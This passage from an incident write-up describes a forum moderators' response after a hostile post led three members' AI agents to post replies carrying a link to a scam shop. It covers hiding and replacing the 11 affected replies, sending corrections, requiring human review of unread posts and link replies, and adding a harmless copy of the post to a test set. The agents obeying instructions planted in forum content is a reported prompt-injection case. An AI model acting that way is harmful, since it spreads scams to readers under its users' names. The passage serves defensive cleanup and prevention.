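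To find the damage, moderators list every reply that the three members' agents have submitted since the hostile post appeared. Nine of the 14 replies contain the link. They then search the whole forum for the link and find two more replies, which lack the server's label because a fourth member pasted them into the ordinary reply box.

Moderators hide these 11 replies and keep copies, in case they need the evidence or have hidden one by mistake. They replace each one with a short notice warning readers about the shop. They also remove the link from posts that quote the replies, clear the server's saved search results and check the other five replies before leaving them up. The forum can't recall e-mail notifications, so it sends a correction to everyone who received one. The notices shouldn't blame the three members, because the advice under their names wasn't their own.

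Two of the forum's own rules made the attack possible. The server released the hostile post after a day even though nobody had read it, and replies with links could appear without a moderator's approval. From now on, a person must review both kinds of post before they appear. The operator adds a harmless version of the hostile post to the test collection and tries it on the applications that failed.

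Posting reopens slowly because the attacker may come back another way. Cornelißen reports that Mittwald restored customers' access on November 7 and that attackers struck again five days later through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald shut off access a second time and restored it on November 13, but kept the MCP server offline.
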